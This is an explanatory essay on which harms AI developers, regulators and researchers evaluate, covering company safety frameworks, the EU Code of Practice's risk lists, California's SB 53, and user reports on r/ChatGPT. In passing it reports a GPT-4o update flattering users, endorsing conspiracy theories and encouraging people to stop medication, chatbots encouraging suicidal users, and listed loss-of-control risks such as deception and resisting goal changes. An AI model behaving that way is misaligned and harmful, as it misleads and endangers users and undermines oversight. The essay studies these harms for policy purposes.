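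In a separate comparison of the 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute judged some of them more generously than Stelling and colleagues did. Under the heading of unknown risks, it credited Google DeepMind with a promise to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains where severe risks may arise", and it also listed Meta's workshops. Stelling and colleagues apparently thought that neither was much of a commitment before release. Both readings are defensible, since a company that promises to keep looking has made some commitment but hasn't said who will look, how often, or whom they will ask.

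According to the same comparison, Anthropic did explain one omission. It consulted experts about highly persuasive models and decided the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its 2025 commitments. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion can exclude a risk for much the same reason.

### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Developers might overlook harms that would embarrass them, and the usual remedy is to bring in outside evaluators. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and safeguards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations work with different developers, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate.

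The rest of the money comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and this concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. This doesn't show that the evaluators are biased. Companies pay their own auditors, and this can work when the auditors have professional duties and legal liability, but AI evaluators have fewer such protections. The study also covered only disclosed funding, so the true network may be more entangled or more diverse.

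Control over publication may matter as much as money. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies 0% on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or help design capability tests. An evaluator's contract might still grant the right to publish, but the public can't tell that from the company's framework.

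However, even if developers handed all their internal tests to outsiders, the tests would cover the same harms unless the tasks changed. When a developer invites an independent laboratory to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the laboratory's report may be more credible than the developer's, but it won't cover data workers or lonely users.

Outsiders are more likely to widen the list of threats if they can choose their own questions. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a group from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, argues that the means of reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports and rules of engagement for the researchers who look for flaws. Someone who noticed a harm that no developer was looking for would then at least have a recognised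 way to report it.

### Grades for current harms

The Future of Life Institute also gives each company separate grades for "Risk Assessment", which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers, and for "Current Harms". Seven experts reviewed the evidence and chose how to weigh it, and the published grade is the average of their grades. The table lists these grades alongside the average detail of each company's release reports in the ICML study and the SaferAI score for its safety framework.

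| Company | Detail of release reports (0–3) | Safety framework | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 1.30 | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.18 | 21% | D+ | D- |
| Cohere | 1.00 | 8% | not graded | not graded |
| Mistral | 0.32 | none published | F | F |
| xAI | 0.00 | 16% | D- | F |

The companies rank quite differently from column to column. Cohere's release reports contain about twice as much detail on social impacts as Anthropic's, yet its framework has the lowest score of the twelve and Anthropic's has the highest. Meta does well on release reports and badly on current harms. Its well-documented older models raise its average in the first column, while the index grades its recent conduct.

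Four of the nine companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have a lower grade for Current Harms than for Risk Assessment. Four others have a higher one, including Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese company Z.ai, which each got an F for Risk Assessment and a C- for Current Harms. Mistral failed both. The grades therefore don't clearly suggest that companies generally take severe future risks more seriously than present harms.

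But the two grades measure different things. Risk Assessment covers how thoroughly a company tests its models. Current Harms has nine indicators, including user privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the models' results on four sets of safety benchmarks. A company could do well on these without running any social-impact evaluations itself, because outsiders can run the benchmarks. The grade therefore can't show how widely a company has investigated the harms people experience.

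The choice of indicators also reflects the Institute's concerns. In another part of its index, the Institute gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. In 2026, it added two indicators to Current Harms, military use and how companies respond to major safety incidents. Adding them may have changed some grades without any change in the companies' behaviour.

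### Harms that fall outside every count

Each of these studies starts from its own list of harms, so it can't reveal gaps in the coverage of harms that aren't on the list. Emotional dependence, for example, isn't among the seven dimensions that Reuel and colleagues scored. They deliberately kept to properties that developers can often assess without knowing how people will use the model, and left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality. A developer could get the top score of 3 on all seven dimensions without ever having asked whether its users were losing touch with their friends.

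The study does little more for a person stalked by a partner. Its privacy dimension covers models that memorise or leak personal information, but in the stalking case the partner supplies the material, so the model leaks nothing.

The counts are still useful. Reuel and colleagues chose dimensions that they could score consistently across 186 reports, which would be impossible with an open-ended list of everything that might trouble a user. They acknowledge that their categories are not exhaustive and may miss neglected harms that are harder to quantify. The gaps they found are probably the easier ones to see, because researchers had already named them.

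Post-release reports might fill some of the remaining gaps. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes Partnership on AI's review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The review tracks how far 13 developers share information about how their models are used, support research on societal effects after release, and report incidents. Evidence of dependence would probably appear in this usage information, research and incident reporting.

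The Future of Life Institute's new indicator on major incidents already includes some of the worst cases, because it covers how companies handle harms that their systems caused or allegedly caused. The index notes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves before they died by suicide. A user who has only become isolated, and hasn't told anyone, would be unlikely to appear in the indicator.

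## What do laws and public bodies require evaluators to cover?

A company usually breaks no rule when it leaves a harm off its list of threats, because it wrote the list itself. Governments can remove that choice by putting a list into law. The European Union has tried to do this, and the drafting of its rules led to a dispute over whether the list should include discrimination, loss of privacy and similar harms alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

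### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

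Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

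The second half would cover many of the harms that critics accuse developers of ignoring, such as discrimination, which violates a fundamental right, and a rise in suicides, which harms public health. But the first half could exclude the same harms, since employers discriminated long before the latest models existed, and weaker models are biased too. The scope of the law therefore depends heavily on how strictly one reads "specific".

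The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and they took comments from companies, academics and civil society. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336.

### How discrimination left the main list

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, named six types of systemic risk. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, lists them as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

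The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight and kept the other five risks. Signatories would have had to treat all five as systemic. The discrimination entry covered, for example, models that many organisations use in high-stakes automated decisions and that treat large numbers of people illegally. It applied to biased models but excluded deliberate misuse by people who want to discriminate.

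The same draft listed privacy violations, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images separately, as "additional risks for consideration". Signatories had to consider these when looking for further systemic risks, but did not have to classify any of them as systemic.

The drafters also said they had chosen the five main risks by considering whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, how fast it could materialise, whether the harm was reversible, and whether a model's developer could assess it. OpenAI and Meta use similar criteria for their own lists. In December the drafters evidently thought large-scale discrimination met their criteria well enough to be included, though they didn't say a risk had to meet every one.

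In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", which also lists privacy and abusive images. Under the draft, signatories commit to "selecting" the systemic risks that are significant enough to need further assessment.

According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology, the move meant that a company had to define severity levels for a risk in the appendix only if it selected that risk itself. For every risk on the main list, it had to define these levels, including one that it would not accept. The draft also required independent assessors, but they had to examine only the risks that the company had identified, so an assessor who thought the company had overlooked discrimination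 had no duty to say so.

### The drafters' reasons and the objections

The drafters relied mainly on the first half of the definition. In a statement accompanying the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say the "core component" of systemic risk is that it is specific to capabilities at the frontier. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the Commission to state clearly that the duties cover only such risks.

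They also argued that other laws were better suited to the risks in the appendix. CDT quotes the third draft as citing the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law, and its laws on digital services and digital markets. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a product built on a model, such as a tool that ranks job applications. Whether a biased model breaks the law often depends on the product. A model that associates certain names with lower competence does more harm when it screens applicants than when it writes poems, and the company that builds the screening tool knows how the model will be used.

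*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from organisations including the 5Rights Foundation and Article 19, criticised the change as a shift from investigating risks to choosing them. The letter also cites an earlier protest from the politicians who had negotiated the Act, among them the European Parliament's lead negotiator. They argued that systemic risks are significant because of their reach or foreseeable effects and do not need to be narrowed further by severity.

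Part of the objectors' case is that a flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use spreads to all of their products, whether or not the flaw is new. CDT pointed out that the Act describes systemic risk as growing with both capabilities and reach, and that one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. It would be odd for lawmakers to have mentioned bias if it could never be specific enough to count as a systemic risk.

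CDT also argued on the drafters' own terms, citing research on prejudice against African American English in which larger language models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds for newer models, some discrimination does grow with capability. This is useful evidence against excluding discrimination as a category, but it comes from one line of research on one dialect and doesn't show that only the most advanced models have the problem.

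The drafters have a reasonable case on the wording alone. The definition includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which would have little effect if every harm from a widely used model counted. But the phrase supports testing each risk individually, not moving a whole category to an optional list in advance. Bias in a particular model might pass or fail that test, and the only way to find out is to examine the model.

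The argument about other laws is weaker, because CDT found gaps in each of them:

- **The AI Act's rules for systems** may not apply, since a product built on a high-risk model isn't necessarily a high-risk product. When they do apply, the product's maker has to manage only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of the product or by providing technical information. It may be unable to change the underlying model.
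- **Data protection law** applies to some models and not others, depending on whether they contain personal data in a form that somebody could extract. Regulators decide this case by case.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, but only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models doesn't have this duty.
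- **The Digital Markets Act** regulates designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of fundamental rights at all.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar point with a comparison to cars, saying that regulators set safety standards for an engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle built around it. The comparison fits faults in the engine better than harms that depend on how somebody drives, and discrimination can come from either the model or how it is used. The builder of a screening tool can test its own product, but a hundred builders would then be looking separately for a fault that the model's developer could have found once.

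The chairs also gave a practical reason for the change. As quoted in the civil society letter, they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of safety framework that many companies already had. The letter objects that nearly all of those frameworks ignored human rights and child sexual abuse, so a Code with the same scope would leave them out too. It also expresses a fear that the chairs were under pressure to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign it. A voluntary code needs signatures, but it adds less if it closely follows what companies already do.

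### What the final chapter requires

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has a main list of four "specified systemic risks":

1. **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, from attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
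2. **Loss of control**, which may arise from, for example, deception, self-replication or a model's resistance to changes in its goals.
3. **Cyber offence**, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
4. **Harmful manipulation**, meaning strategic efforts to distort what large groups of people, or people who take important decisions, believe or do.

These are the same four domains that Stelling and colleagues looked for in company frameworks. Discrimination did not return to the main list, but the objectors won a requirement that signatories also search more widely for other systemic risks. The chapter gives starting points for that search.

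A signatory lists the risks its model could pose under five headings taken from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It "will draw upon" examples that include public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. This wording is firmer than that of the third draft, which offered such risks for "potential consideration". The signatory must also take into account what it has learned from monitoring its models after release, from serious incidents and near misses, and from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

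The signatory then decides which risks on its list are systemic. Three characteristics are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and the impact can spread at scale. Other characteristics, including speed, irreversibility and growth with the model's reach, are only "contributing". The drafters therefore kept their reading of the definition. Every signatory must consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the discrimination it found is not specific to advanced models and assess it no further.

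Before release, the company must send the AI Office a report that describes how it searched for risks under the five headings. If the report covers bias in only two sentences, an official can ask why. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of these reports only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The rules are also stricter for a specified risk than for one that a company identifies itself. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define measurable risk levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if capability levels aren't suitable. This flexibility is sensible for harms like discrimination, which depend on how a model tends to behave, and it partly answers the objection that such harms don't fit a framework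 built around capability thresholds.

### Whether evaluators have to ask the public

The chapter does mention asking ordinary people. For each systemic risk, signatories must gather information that isn't tied to a particular model, "using methods such as" web searches, literature reviews, incident databases and expert panels. The last method listed is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research methods", which might be used to study how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups".

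This measure recognises participatory research as a source of evidence but does not require it. The items are examples joined by "and/or", so a company could satisfy the measure with literature reviews and expert panels instead, provided its search was broad and deep enough for the risk.

If a company does interview people, the chapter says that the findings will inform the design of its model evaluations and that the company will take them into account when it compiles its first list of risks. Interviews with people who had become dependent on a chatbot could therefore influence both which risks the company considers and how it tests for them.

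The rules for monitoring after release are similar. The company must consider a list of example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, community-led evaluations and "frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders". Considering these methods is easier than carrying them out, and the chapter doesn't specify how many people a company should talk to or what it owes them in return.

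Evaluations must also include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which most company frameworks did not promise. This testing could bring in concerns from outside, but it is part of analysing a risk the company has already identified, so it is more likely to find a new route to a cyberattack than a new kind of harm.

Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. They cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Stelling and colleagues had found no company framework that promised outsiders this freedom to publish. The access is again for studying systemic risks. The suggested qualifications for a company's own evaluation team (a PhD,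 a published test, or three years of relevant work) also favour specialists, though a company could interpret "equivalent experience" more broadly.

### A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot

Suppose a distressed user talks to a chatbot for several hours a day, the chatbot encourages the user's thoughts of suicide, and the user dies. The Code treats the danger of this happening quite differently from the death itself.

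Among the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation comes close to covering a chatbot that goes along with one person's despair. Its description mentions persuasion over many turns of conversation, but it concerns strategic distortion aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, which such a chatbot does not do. A developer could reasonably decide that harm from such a chatbot falls outside the main list.

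It falls within the wider search because public mental health is one of the examples signatories must draw on. The outcome depends on the three essential characteristics. With hundreds of millions of users, or many companion apps built on one model, the harm could plausibly have a significant impact and spread at scale. Specificity is harder to establish. A developer could argue that people became attached to much simpler chatbots, and that an older model could encourage a suicidal user just as well. A critic could answer that newer models remember more, sound more understanding and hold people's attention for longer, and that these abilities make the dependence so strong.

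Researchers could test both arguments. For example, they could compare how models of different strengths respond over long conversations with a simulated user who becomes increasingly distressed. If the stronger models responded worse, there would be a better case for calling the risk systemic. If they responded better, which is possible because developers train them to respond well in a crisis, the most advanced models might be the safest available. Because the Code ties the duty to those frontier models, the risk would then fail its test even though people were still dying.

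A signatory must report to the AI Office within 10 days if it learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model directly or indirectly led to someone's death. A single death is enough to require a report. For serious harm to a person's mental or physical health, the limit is 15 days. The report must identify the victim or affected group and the chain of events.

The company must then consider incidents like this when it next compiles its list of risks, and an incident can also require it to update its report on the model. So a company may have to reconsider a harm it dismissed before release if people later suffer from it. This depends on the company hearing about the death, which may not happen if the family never reads the conversations. The Code also does little for a user who has withdrawn from friends but hasn't suffered serious harm that anyone has recognised.

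### Signing and enforcement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

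The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

As of May 2026, OpenAI had set no capability levels for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. Monitoring manipulation after release instead may be scientifically sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets a company omit such levels only for risks other than those four. If the AI Office accepted the omission, companies would have more discretion over the specified risks than the Code's text suggests.

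Enforcement also requires staff who can tell a serious search for risks from a perfunctory one. The chairs argued that the AI Office needed many more technical staff, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years with input from stakeholders. A harm left off the main list in 2025 could then be reconsidered, though the Commission is not obliged to adopt that schedule.

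### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, takes a narrower approach. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

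The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher casualty figure of 100 and the same $1 billion figure. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

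The suicide in the example falls outside California's definition because only one person died and encouraging a suicide is not one of the three routes. More deaths wouldn't change this, because deaths that follow separate conversations are not a single incident. Large-scale discrimination also falls outside the definition, however many people lose jobs or loans, because it causes neither the kind of injury nor the kind of incident the definition requires.

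A defender of SB 53 could point to SB 243, a separate California law from 2025 that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. The EU drafters had the same division of labour in mind for discrimination, and here another law does address the harm directly. But SB 243 regulates the operator of a product, and doesn't require the developer of the underlying model to find out before release whether the model becomes more dangerous to distressed people over a long conversation.

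### The British institute's remit

A public body can also study a harm that no law requires companies to test for. The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the EU chapter noted. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

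The new name appeared to rule out many of the social harms that civil society groups were trying to keep in the EU Code at about the same time, but the institute's research has been somewhat broader. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered biology, cyber offence and loss of control, and included a survey of more than 2,000 people in the UK about emotional uses of AI. A third had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day.

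The institute also studied an online community of AI companion users, whose members described symptoms of withdrawal when the service went down. Emotional dependence is not obviously a security risk, and no capability threshold at OpenAI or Meta covers it. The institute was free to choose its research questions, so it could investigate dependence anyway, but it could also stop whenever its priorities changed. No developer would have to act on the results.

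## What do affected people report, and when does it count as evidence?

People describe how AI has helped or harmed them in surveys, app reviews, news stories and online forums, and their accounts can include harms that aren't on any official list. These accounts show what people care about, but developers and regulators also need to know how strong they are as evidence. For example, a hundred angry posts could appear because a product is hurting a hundred thousand people or because one post went viral.

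### What people raise

In polls that the computer scientist Emma Pierson presented at a workshop in August 2026, AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Dai (2026), who describes the results in *Who is the public?*, trusts polls to capture a broad mood but puts little weight on the exact percentages, partly because people who answer questions for low pay may not be typical.

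A negative mood doesn't show which harms people have in mind. Someone may dislike AI because of a threat on developers' lists, such as engineered viruses, or because of something the lists leave out, such as a data centre near their home. Dai mentions national polls in which new data centres were about as unpopular as nuclear and coal plants, or more so.

Experts don't agree on one list of priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% picked the top concern, weapons and cyberattacks, about twice the 12.5% expected from random picking. Concentration of power got 23.5% and disinformation 22.1%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth for severity. The difference may mean that experts have worries a severity scale doesn't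 capture, though the two rankings aren't strictly comparable because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

Members of the public can name many risks when given a concrete situation. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) showed 960 people in the United States scenarios of AI failures and got a wider range of answers than earlier work had suggested. But people who use AI competently may not know about harms caused by how companies develop it, so a survey of users is a poor way to learn about the working conditions of people who label data.

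People also report harms and benefits together. *The AI Invisibility Effect* (2026) covers 176,658 app reviews that mention AI, of which 32.1% expressed concerns, 45.3% benefits, and 29.0% both. Only about 3% expressed a concern without a benefit. Some people want fewer safeguards. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of online creative communities, 17 of 93 ethics posts were about misuse and safety, and these included complaints that safety measures made the output worse.

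Public concern overlaps with the threats that developers test for. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD found growing media coverage of AI incidents involving cyberattacks and fraud, as well as child safety, synthetic media and disruption to jobs. Researchers have also surveyed people about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk. The audience had chosen to attend, though, and a question about existential risk can't show whether someone worries more about losing a job.

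### Three years of posts on r/ChatGPT

Researchers can avoid suggesting topics to people by studying what they write unprompted. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. They excluded deleted posts and those with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. The median author posted once, so the results don't come from a few frequent posters.

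The researchers derived the topics from the posts instead of choosing them beforehand. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trained a sparse autoencoder to find 128 recurring features. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that describes each item using a few features from a larger set. A language model named the features, and the researchers kept 86, discarding those that were too generic, too rare, or about images, video and product releases. They then had a language model label every post, tracked each feature's share of daily posts, and checked whether its trend changed at any of twelve major model releases.

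Many of the findings are mundane. People asked fewer questions about how to log in and speculated less about the future, and more of them complained that the product didn't work as expected. But posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upwards when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

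This doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the increase, because the analysis allowed trends to change only on release dates, and OpenAI had introduced a memory feature in April. Posts about therapy also aren't necessarily complaints. About 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship described a positive impact from ChatGPT, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Therapy posts were more than twice as likely as the average post to raise privacy concerns, while companionship posts rarely did. Only 364 posts had both labels, so the two uses are largely separate.

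People showed how strongly they felt in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. In the following week, 1,332 posts expressed frustration with the new version, unhappiness about losing the old one, or distress over missing conversations. At least 406, or 30.5%, involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI researchers had estimated that companionship and social-emotional issues made up about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. People are more likely to post when they are upset, so the 30.5% doesn't measure how common the problem is. But a use's share of messages doesn't show how much it matters to the people who depend on it.

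Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring method that tests, as new posts arrive, whether a chosen feature has risen more than 5% above its earlier average. On the historical data, it would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's behaviour became a public issue after an update made the model flatter its users.

The researchers selected the therapy feature by hand, already knowing that it had turned out to matter. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and it is unclear whether anyone would have thought it important. The version of the therapy feature learned from the first 16 weeks of posts never triggered an alert. OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in its August 2024 documentation for GPT-4o, and news outlets were writing about chatbot therapy by late 2024. An alert in October would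 therefore have been useful mainly as evidence that a concern OpenAI had already named was growing.

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, so the forum is only a rough guide to ChatGPT's users and an even rougher one to people who are affected by AI without using it.

### Five ways a concern can differ from a listed threat

Some posts on r/ChatGPT raise concerns about societal collapse and existential threats, which are close to what developers already test for. Other concerns differ from the listed threats in one or more of five ways, and what an evaluator can do about each concern depends on how it differs.

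People who become dependent on a chatbot describe a source of harm that tests for weapons or hacking do not cover. To assess it, evaluators need a new threat model and a new test, such as one for emotional reliance.

A hazard may be on the list but threaten someone the scenario leaves out, such as a small clinic with a neglected server when the scenario assumes a guarded corporate network. Evaluators can then keep the domain but change the target, and they may also need to test in another language. When the software organisation Mozilla collected reports from YouTube users about recommendations they regretted, it found that people who didn't speak English were the worst affected.

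A person who loses their savings to an AI-assisted scam has suffered the kind of loss that Meta's fraud scenario covers, but on a far smaller scale. A suitable test may already exist, but to cover such losses the developer would have to lower the threshold of harm that triggers a response.

**Harm that builds up over time.** A user can slide into delusion over several weeks without any single conversation looking dangerous. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists effects on employment and education among harms that accumulate, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for them.

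**Some people object to the use itself.** In the study of creative communities, 36 of the 93 posts about ethics concerned AI's effects on jobs, creative work and education, and another eight concerned copyright. A test could help predict how many illustrators will lose work, but no test result would satisfy an illustrator who thinks a company had no right to train on their drawings without permission. Similarly, when police use face-recognition software despite a ban, as they did in New Orleans, making the software more accurate wouldn't make its use legitimate. Someone with the authority to forbid the use, such as a court, a legislature or the company's management, has to answer these objections.

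The categories overlap. For example, dependence on a chatbot is another hazard and also builds up over time. A developer could also abuse the sorting by dismissing an awkward complaint as a moral objection to avoid testing the factual claim inside it. It is safer to split a complaint into its parts and ask whether any observation would change the person's mind about each one.

### From one report to a pattern

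One authentic transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can tell someone to stop taking their medication, but not how often this happens or whether some groups of users get worse advice than others.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system for answering such questions. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. Those reporting can include people who don't use the system themselves, such as patients whose doctors use AI to take notes, or relatives of someone who talks to a chatbot all day.

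Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news events involving any AI system. They can show roughly how often the press covers deepfakes, but not whether the latest version of a particular chatbot has become worse. Developers' feedback buttons collect responses about a specific product, but a thumbs-down doesn't explain what went wrong. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes the result as a large but shallow pool of feedback.

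A small trial suggests that people will write fuller reports, at least for two weeks. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 26 college students filed 206 reports about their conversations with ChatGPT. Each report linked the transcript to the student's purpose, the outcome and a satisfaction rating, so a researcher can see when an answer that looks fine was useless for the task.

Even when reports are good, someone has to look for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. This may help the customer. Academics have also found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from analysing them together. By contrast, officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine,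 and have discovered several this way.

In April 2025, social media briefly served as such a system. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter helped by showing that many people had the same problem. At around the same time, Reddit users were describing severe delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, but the response was less decisive. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was also harder to fix, because no single update had caused it.

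The two cases show the weakness of relying on problems to go viral. Excessive flattery affected almost everyone, and screenshots of it were funny. A fault that affects only people who write in one dialect, or only patients on a certain drug, might never attract enough attention.

What a reporting system can achieve also depends on who runs it. A developer knows when it changed the product and can change it back, but it can ignore reports or define the problem too narrowly. An outside organisation can pressure the developer through the press or the courts, but usually has little information beyond the reports. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool can't repair it, but can tell its doctors when not to trust it.

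### Testing whether one group reports too often

People often can't tell from their own experience whether they have suffered discrimination. A rejected loan applicant, for example, doesn't know how the bank treated other applicants. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that checks, after each new individual report, whether any subgroup is over-represented among the reports.

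The test compares the subgroup's share of the reports, μ, with its share of the system's users, μ⁰. The administrator picks a factor β and tests the hypothesis that μ is no more than β times μ⁰. Setting β = 1 tests for any over-representation, while β = 2 tests whether the group's share of reports is more than twice its share of users.

The paper's main version works like a series of bets against that hypothesis. After report number *t*, the evidence ω becomes

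ω_t = ω_(t−1) + ln(1 + λ_t(x_t − βμ⁰)),

where x_t is 1 if the report came from the subgroup and 0 if it didn't. The stake λ_t determines how much each report counts. The algorithm adjusts the stake as it goes, but has to set it before seeing the next report. The test flags the subgroup when ω reaches ln(*k*/α), where *k* is the number of subgroups under test and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm.

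It is easier to follow this as multiplication. Suppose that a subgroup makes up 10% of users, β is 1 and the stake stays at 3. Starting from 1, the administrator multiplies by 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7 for each report from the subgroup, and by 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7 for each other report. If the subgroup sends exactly 10% of reports, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1,

so the bet is fair and the product has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The administrator can therefore check after every report and reject the hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 20.

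If four of the first ten reports come from the subgroup, the product is 3.7⁴ × 0.7⁶, or about 22, and the test raises an alarm. If only three do, the product is about 4. The order also matters, because the test stops as soon as the product crosses the threshold. Three subgroup reports among the first five would already bring it to about 25. The paper limits the stake to 1, which makes its test more cautious here. The multiplier would be at most 1.9 for a report from the subgroup and at least 0.9 for any other report, so four subgroup reports out of ten would give a product of only about 7.

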